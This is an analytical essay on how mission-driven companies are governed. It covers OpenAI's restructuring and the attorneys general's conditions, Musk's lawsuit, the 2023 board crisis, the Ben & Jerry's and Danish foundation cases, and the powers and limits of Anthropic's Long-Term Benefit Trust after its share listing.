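OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding certificate said it was not organised for anyone's private gain and irrevocably dedicated its property to safe AI research. Latsonas quotes Altman telling an interviewer in 2017, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." Humanity as a whole can't question a chief executive, so in practice the job of holding OpenAI accountable fell to officials. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

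By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it needed, so it created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary could earn up to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). The nonprofit's board still had formal control and used it in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who was back within five days.

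The cap on profits became an obstacle as OpenAI needed more money, and in 2024 the company proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to reconsider, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The conversion took effect in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on their returns.

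The attorneys general probably changed a decision that mattered a great deal to OpenAI and its backers. No one has yet shown that the PBC statute has had a comparable effect. The account of the attorneys general's influence comes largely from Jennings's own office, but OpenAI did drop its original plan.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings each set conditions for not contesting the conversion. Bonta's are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), while Jennings attached hers to a formal statement of no objection. The two sets of conditions overlap heavily.

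The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can remove the PBC's directors as well as appoint them, as long as it keeps its special shares. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The memorandum is also much stricter on safety than Delaware's statute. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.

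California also secured a continuing right to question OpenAI, so on paper the company still answers to the attorney general for its purpose now that the reorganisation is over. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its special shares, and it must pay reasonable costs for experts to help review the change. Senior managers must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress every year, whereas the statute requires one only every two years and only for shareholders. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

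These safeguards have gaps. An attorney general is entitled to notice of a change but can't veto it, so one who objected would have to negotiate or go to court quickly. The Foundation's board may give up its special shares. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", so it's unclear whether directors must ignore profit when they choose, say, a launch date. On all other matters, they balance interests as directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily do.

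The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, counted 20 concessions and judged the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. His objection is about power in practice, which a list of formal rights cannot establish. There is no clear public sign that either attorney general has since enforced the 2025 terms or agreed to change them, although California did sue OpenAI over its safeguards in November 2026.

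### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. In a federal lawsuit filed in August 2024, he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, he sought $150 billion for charity, the unwinding of the for-profit structure and Altman's removal from the board.

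OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had wanted control of the company, left when he did not get it, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. The three-week trial in Oakland produced evidence that helped each side. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out, and he disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). But he and Altman both testified that Musk had demanded control.

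The case was decided on whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed, not on any of this. OpenAI argued that he was too late, since he had stopped donating in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to settle the point herself because it depended on disputed facts. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. That was the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they never reached the others. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

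OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, denied that the finding that Musk sued too late was a technicality, arguing that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits exist partly to prevent that. But the finding doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to the public, which had no control over when Musk sued. Murray and Andhov see the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Donors usually have no right to sue over how a charity uses their money, and a donor who can afford such a trial may, like Musk, have business reasons for suing.

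Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers had remarked that substantial evidence supported the jury, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to concern a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, a court would still have to hear the question of purpose. California's attorney general may be better placed to raise that question, because the 2025 memorandum reserves all of his rights and depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information. So far he has chosen to supervise the new structure rather than contest it.

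## Directors and trustees who can overrule investors

Attorneys general and courts usually become involved only after a company has made its plans. A few companies have also given internal "mission guardians" the power to overrule investors for the sake of the company's purpose. These guardians are directors or trustees whom investors do not choose.

A guardian typically owns few shares or none, and holds her power in order to protect the company's purpose. An ordinary independent director has no job or business ties with the company, but shareholders elect her and can replace her. A founder with extra votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can overrule other investors, but he is a large investor himself, so he loses money when the company forgoes profit. He may also use his votes for any lawful end.

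### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control of the business. Its directors chose their own successors and had to pursue the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity. Investors knew this, and OpenAI had told them in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

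Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the chair, held two of the board's six seats. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. At noon on Friday 17 November, they dismissed Altman in a video call. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, had learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Brockman resigned in protest.

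Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

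On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. By Wednesday the board had agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo left, two new directors joined, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

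Some of the directors' reasons have since come out in sworn testimony. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Their testimony matches the reason they gave at the time, though they were also defending their own decision.

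None of this shows that Altman was about to release something dangerous. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the episode for OpenAI's new board and concluded that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety. But the loss of trust still bears on safety, because a board can't judge whether its company's products are safe if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it.

The board used its formal power to fire Altman on Friday and still legally held that power on Monday. No court had questioned it, and no investor could remove a director. But it stopped being effective once Microsoft offered to hire the staff, because they could then leave together. The directors could keep Altman out only by accepting a company with about 70 employees. Many of the staff were superstakeholders whose shares would have become worthless if the company collapsed, and the directors had given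 them almost no evidence to weigh against that loss. A fuller explanation might not have been enough, since Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence and still signed the staff letter threatening to leave.

### Fried and Reiter's argument

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, draw a general warning from OpenAI's crisis and an earlier one at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. Their argument has five steps:

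1. A purpose such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that a company cannot reward guardians for achieving it.
2. Guardians choose their own successors and investors cannot dismiss them, so they answer to nobody but themselves.
3. They may therefore do too little, because investors, founders and staff press them to put profit first and they gain nothing by resisting.
4. They may also do too much, and impose losses that a board chosen by investors would not risk.
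5. In doing too much, they may defeat their own purpose.

Fried and Reiter use "double trouble" to describe guardians who hurt both investors and their own cause. They argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed, most of the directors who had distrusted him left, and Murati and Sutskever later departed to start competing companies.

They count only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose purpose conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider Anthropic's "kill switch" the safer design for investors. It gave a large majority of stockholders an explicit power to end the arrangement, which neither of the other companies did. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

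### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2026

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the brand. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board in which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats. These directors elected one another, and only they could remove one of their own. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block a use of the trademark that they reasonably judged harmful to it. Unilever kept control of finances, operations and the choice of chief executive.

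Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disputes private for two decades. According to the directors, Unilever's chief executive for the brand proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. They objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If their account is accurate, the directors made Unilever give up money for the sake of the brand's mission without a public dispute.

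In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, when it expired at the end of 2022. Fried and Reiter explain that Zinger could not withdraw from the West Bank alone, because Israeli law forbade him to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel, but the directors publicly disowned that promise.

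At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him full ownership of the local business, including rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. This allowed him to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely.

Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. Unilever settled in December 2022, promising two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and censored statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 2025, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted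 an audit. At the end of that year it spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company.

Unlike Unilever, Magnum immediately introduced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors. The limit applied retroactively and disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors left rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The departures cut the board from eight members to two, both chosen by the parent company, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry’s board*. Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

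On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, although they could still challenge the new eligibility rules (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, 2026). Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Cohen objected that the company had appointed them improperly to weaken the social mission, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026).

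### How well the argument holds up

Ben & Jerry's turned out to be a poor example of directors who answer to nobody, since a new owner removed them within weeks by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, reply that the legality of the removal is disputed and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if the directors were untouchable. That fairly describes the damage up to 2025. But the August ruling also left the directors unable to enforce most of their rights in court, so they were much less protected than they seemed.

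OpenAI's guardians answer to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in 2025 obtained lasting rights to question them. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, the means or the political clout to intervene effectively. They use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean that investors can replace the guardians.

An official who intervenes may have motives of his own. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, planned to sell its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning the sale cost the trust, which pays for a school for needy children, about $850 million.

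The claim that guardians hurt investors is sound, but the size of the harm at Unilever is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the West Bank announcement, but acknowledge that it published disappointing results in the same period. Its chief executive's departure also followed a failed bid for a large healthcare business. Gioino puts the states' sales of Unilever holdings at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of the company's value.

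Fried and Reiter's most original claim is that guardians defeat their own purpose, but the boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI may instead have failed because they had too little effective power. The Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever could give the Israeli business away, and OpenAI's lost because the staff could leave. If the boards were too weak, making directors easier to remove would not help. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

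It is also unclear how badly either purpose suffered. Zinger did not receive the English trademarks, so the directors did not lose on every point. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI became less safe after 2023, and Murati and Sutskever might have left anyway. In a May 2024 article in *The Economist* headlined "AI firms mustn't govern themselves", Toner and McCauley called for stronger checks from outside the company, whereas Fried and Reiter want to give investors a stronger check inside the company.

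Three companies are too few to settle the matter. Only two of them had directors or trustees whom investors had no agreed way to remove, and both suffered a public crisis. Even if only a third of all such arrangements ended in a crisis, two out of two would do so by chance one time in nine. The two crises also had very different causes, so it is hard to predict from them what would happen at another company with such an arrangement.

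### Foundations that own companies

Self-appointed foundation boards control many of Denmark's best-known businesses, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, and outside investors buy the shares anyway. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

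Fried and Reiter set these companies aside because their foundations want roughly what investors want. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to support research and good causes, and it needs the company's dividends to pay for them. OpenAI's Foundation also benefits from profit, since it owns part of the business, but its mission may require it to stop a profitable product. The Danish record therefore does not prove that guardians can make a company forgo profit. It does count against the broader idea that people whom investors cannot dismiss will eventually run a company badly.

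In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs, its foundation disagreed with the board over how quickly to change course. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. The foundation prevailed, but it was seeking better commercial results, so staff and investors had little reason to revolt.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann, found that foundation-owned companies tended to perform better when the foundation kept more distance from the company, for example by having fewer people on both boards. Nearly all the directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the board of the business, whereas Anthropic's trustees appoint other people to the company's board. The study measured financial performance, but the same reasoning applies to safety,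 because someone who helped make a decision is badly placed to judge it.

Thomson Reuters, which Fried and Reiter do not discuss, is a closer match. When the Reuters news agency sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave trustees a single "founders share" that can outvote all other shares to protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. Unbiased news can cost money, so this purpose can conflict with profit, though less sharply than OpenAI's does. The arrangement has lasted four decades without a public crisis.

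The Reuters principles forbid control by any one interest, yet in 2007 the trustees accepted a merger that gave the Thomson family a majority of the combined company, in return for the family's promise to uphold the principles. A narrow power to protect a clearly defined purpose may survive longer than general control of a business, but here the trustees gave way on the rule they were meant to protect when a large enough deal came along.

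### Whether a guardian whom investors can dismiss still guards anything

Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They expect investors not to use it when humanity is truly in danger, because few investors would want a catastrophe and the rest would fear public anger or government action. This argument works if everyone agrees about the danger, but guardians matter most when they see a danger that investors, with money at stake, do not.

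How much protection such a guardian keeps depends on the majority needed to remove her and on who holds the votes. If removal takes 75% of the votes, holders of just over 25% can save her. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trustees may depend more on them than on outside investors.

A guardian's power also depends on how much her decision would cost. In the invented example, the three-month delay cost the developer $6 billion, less than half a percent of its $1.3 trillion value. Investors would be unlikely to organise a vote over that, so a guardian who insisted on the delay could probably get it. They would organise quickly if she wanted to withdraw the main product for a year. A guardian whom investors can dismiss can therefore impose many small sacrifices but will struggle to impose a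 very large one, and the very large ones may matter most in AI.

Leaving the switch out of the charter does not solve this problem. OpenAI's investors had no legal way to dismiss the board in 2023, yet within five days the staff and Microsoft had forced most of it out. With a formal switch, guardians at least know their limits, and investors can overrule them without threatening to destroy the company.

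A company could instead let a court or a public official remove guardians who neglect its purpose. The guardians would then not answer to the investors they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are a partial step toward this. But Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

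## Anthropic's trust before and after the stock-market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, included the kill switch that Fried and Reiter preferred. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing number of its directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its founders just over half of the ordinary votes. The trust remained in place, but the power to override it appears to have passed from investors to the founders and employees.

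### The trust as designed in 2023

Shareholders of an ordinary company can elect, remove and sue its directors. When Anthropic announced the trust, it argued that these rights push directors to put shareholders first. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public whom an AI model might harm have no contract with its maker and nothing to bargain with. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already allowed its directors to weigh such harm. It created the trust as "a different kind of stockholder" to hold them accountable for doing so.

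The trust received a special class of shares, Class T, with very little financial value. These shares gave it the right to elect and remove one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years and gave investors a board seat at the same time. The trust was meant for extreme cases, and the company did not expect it to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. For example, it was meant to ensure that managers had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush to be first to market.

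Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, had worked closely on technology risk. The other three, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, led charities.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the trust's legal structure, which they helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may withhold some, such as customers' secrets. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a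 pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so its founding agreement allows Anthropic itself, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce it. The company and these investors would be the ones entitled to sue the trustees if they did nothing while the company behaved recklessly.

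The trust's designers expected to have made mistakes, and provided three ways to change its powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, a provision that Morley and colleagues call a "failsafe" that protects shareholders. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

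Anthropic did not say in its announcement how large that majority was. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75% of the voting power from September 2023, or alternatively separate majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. Reports in 2026 put the threshold at 85%, which would let holders of just over 15% of the votes keep the trust in place. The founders and staff together probably had that many.

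Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. In October 2026 loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that this power must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust was also party to an unpublished voting agreement that might have limited its choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October, four days before the company published its prospectus.

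### What each class of share can do

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve new voting power for its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of the prospectus, sets out five classes of stock. The public could buy only Class A, at $83 a share.

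| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of all stock) and Google (13.4%) | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
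| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the remaining three directors, so the founders can fill those seats however public shareholders vote. According to Lichtenberg, the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which takes them further above half of the votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company.

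The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) noticed in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call a co-founder.

If Anthropic's founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their equity, they will have about 2% of the company and just over half of the general votes. Forgone profit would then cost them far less than it costs Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. That might make them more willing to accept a costly safety decision, but as owners they would also have little to lose from a bad one.

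The trust has four of the board's seven seats, a majority, but Zinner reports that filling one of them requires additional approval. Without that approval, directors the trust had chosen freely would hold only three seats.

### Who can remove the trustees or end the trust

The trustees decide each year whether to renew one another's terms, with no limit on the number of renewals. They must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment. Public shareholders have no part in the process, and the founders' 50.1% gives them no say in it either.

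According to the prospectus, the trust "generally" has sole authority to dismiss the directors it elects. That wording leaves room for exceptions, but a majority in the general vote is not enough to dismiss them.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The employees would probably help through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as "specified protections".

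The listing greatly weakened the outside investors' position, and their kill switch now seems to belong more to the people who run the company. Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, so outsiders cannot reach a simple majority without the founders, let alone 85%. If the old threshold still applied and counted the founders' share in the ordinary way, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%.

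### Three disputes over a delayed model

On the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who "actually gets to say no" when safety and commercial interests conflict. Suppose Anthropic has a profitable model ready, and the four trust-elected directors want three more months of testing. The four directors could impose the delay by outvoting the other three, but the trustees could not order it, because under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

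Investors who object cannot dismiss the four directors or elect replacements for the other three. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company but have no vote on the matter. A shareholder with enough stock could sue, but would have little chance of winning because the directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion.

Investors could sell their shares, and suppliers could offer less generous terms when contracts come up for renewal. Google, for instance, had agreed to provide up to another $10 billion of financing after the listing, subject to conditions. But Anthropic has just raised more than ten times that amount, so it can withstand three months of investor disappointment, and the delay would probably remain in place.

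The founders object, but on paper they lose the board vote four to three. Their 50.1% of shareholder votes is less useful than it sounds, because it only lets them replace the three directors who are already outvoted. They cannot rewrite the charter or merge the company with another, because Delaware law requires the board to approve such a step before shareholders vote on it.

However, they need only persuade one of the four directors, or get the trustees to replace one. The trustees depend on the company for much of what they know about its models, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is in a good position to argue that the tests are unnecessary. The directors could dismiss him, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but they would have to be ready for the staff's reaction.

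The result would also change if the trust had filled only three of its four seats, because the board would then split three to three. Under the charter in force in October 2026, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applied after the listing, one vacancy would be enough for the founders to get their release.

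**The founders and employees object together.** If Mowshowitz is right, they could then override the trust formally as well as in practice, and no one would be left to protect the four directors. How hard this would be depends on how many employees have to agree and whether they can vote in private, since the founders are their managers and could otherwise know who had refused.

OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's could do the same without voting. A vote would be better for the trust than such a threat because it takes time to organise, and the directors could use that time to show the staff their evidence, which OpenAI's board largely failed to do. Many of Anthropic's employees say they joined because of its concern for safety, but they also own stock, so they would have to choose between safety and the value of their shares. The trust can resist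 outside investors more easily than united opposition from the people who build the models.

### Is the trust powerless?

The sharpest early criticism, a post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, began with the failsafe that lets shareholders amend the trust. If a few large investors had enough votes to do so, they could take away its right to elect directors whenever they disliked its decisions, and Anthropic had not published the figures needed to tell whether they did. The post also questioned what it meant that the company and its shareholders could "enforce" the trust. Enforcing a trust ordinarily means suing to make trustees do their duty, which is less alarming than a hidden right to dismiss them, but nobody could rule out such a right without seeing the agreement.

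One participant in the discussion suspected that Google and Amazon have more power than the trust, because otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that investors often accept some risk of losing everything if the likely return is high enough. The two companies' large stakes carry no general votes, which supports the second view.

The published thresholds, if accurate, address much of the original criticism as it relates to investors, but not the newer complaint that the founders have entrenched themselves. Popular AI accepts that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses with a small group for years. Anthropic can reply that the founders elect only a minority of the board and need the employees' help to overrule the trust. These are real limits, and most founder-controlled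 companies have nothing like them. But the founders still manage the company, choose whom it hires and supply much of the information the trustees rely on.

Fried, discussing OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that a governance arrangement has to work for successors "who are not as congenial" as the people now in charge. Anthropic's Class F share partly meets this concern because it disappears when enough founders have left, although that may take decades. The Class T share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share has gone. Much would then depend on trustees whom earlier trustees had picked.

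### Whether the trustees know enough about AI safety

When the prospectus came out, Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust and left by then. One of the five seats was empty. Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, served with Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

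The trustees are distinguished, but none of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The directors it has elected have similar backgrounds. They include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft.

Anthropic always meant the trustees to consider more than safety. In 2023 it listed economic disruption and national security among the harms that market prices would fail to reflect, and Bernanke and Fontaine clearly know about those subjects. When Bernanke joined in June 2026, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said his judgement would help it anticipate how advanced AI affects workers and economies. Trustees also need to be independent and judge people well more than they need to run tests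 themselves.

That defence works for most of what the trust does. It is weaker in the dispute over a delayed model, where the directors must decide whether Anthropic's own scientists have tested the model enough. A director who cannot assess the evidence will find it hard to resist a confident chief executive. Critics have suggested that the trust employ technical staff whom Anthropic cannot dismiss, which would help without requiring every trustee to be a specialist.

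### What the trust has done so far

The trust's main job is to elect directors, and it has been slow to do so. By mid-2024 it had elected one of the five directors, and according to a report quoted in the discussion under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, it would gain a second seat that July. Hastings did not fill that seat until May 2025. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust, and Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's directors a majority.

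The trust kept its board majority for less than six weeks. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had elected, resigned on 22 May, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him, although the trust was entitled to a majority. During those months the board had three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Dario Amodei could break a tie. Meanwhile, the company was preparing one of the largest share sales in history, and shareholders were considering whether to give its founders lasting control.

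There may be good reasons for the delay. People with the right experience and no conflict of interest are hard to find, and Kreps himself presumably left because of a conflict. The empty seat is not known to have decided any vote. But the trust gives up power when it takes months to fill a vacancy, even though nobody has tried to take that power away.

The trustees also advise management. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, ends with their commentary. They reportedly advised on the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Limiting the release meant giving up sales, but that would count in the trust's favour only if managers had planned a general release and changed their minds because the trustees, or the directors they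 elect, objected.

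## Shareholder votes and disclosure to investors

Hart and Zingales expected many shareholders to choose the cleaner policy if a company let them vote on it. The large listed technology companies hold votes on AI every year, so their results indicate how much restraint shareholders want. A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors what could go wrong, and those warnings may be useful to people who own no shares.

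### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Shareholders of a listed American company elect directors and vote on other business at an annual meeting. Most vote beforehand, on a form the company sends out with its proxy statement, which describes each item. According to Ballotpedia, shareholders with a minimum holding can require a vote on their own proposal under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock-market regulator. A holding of $2,000 is enough for someone who has owned the stock for three years. The rule spares campaigners the large expense of reaching every shareholder themselves.

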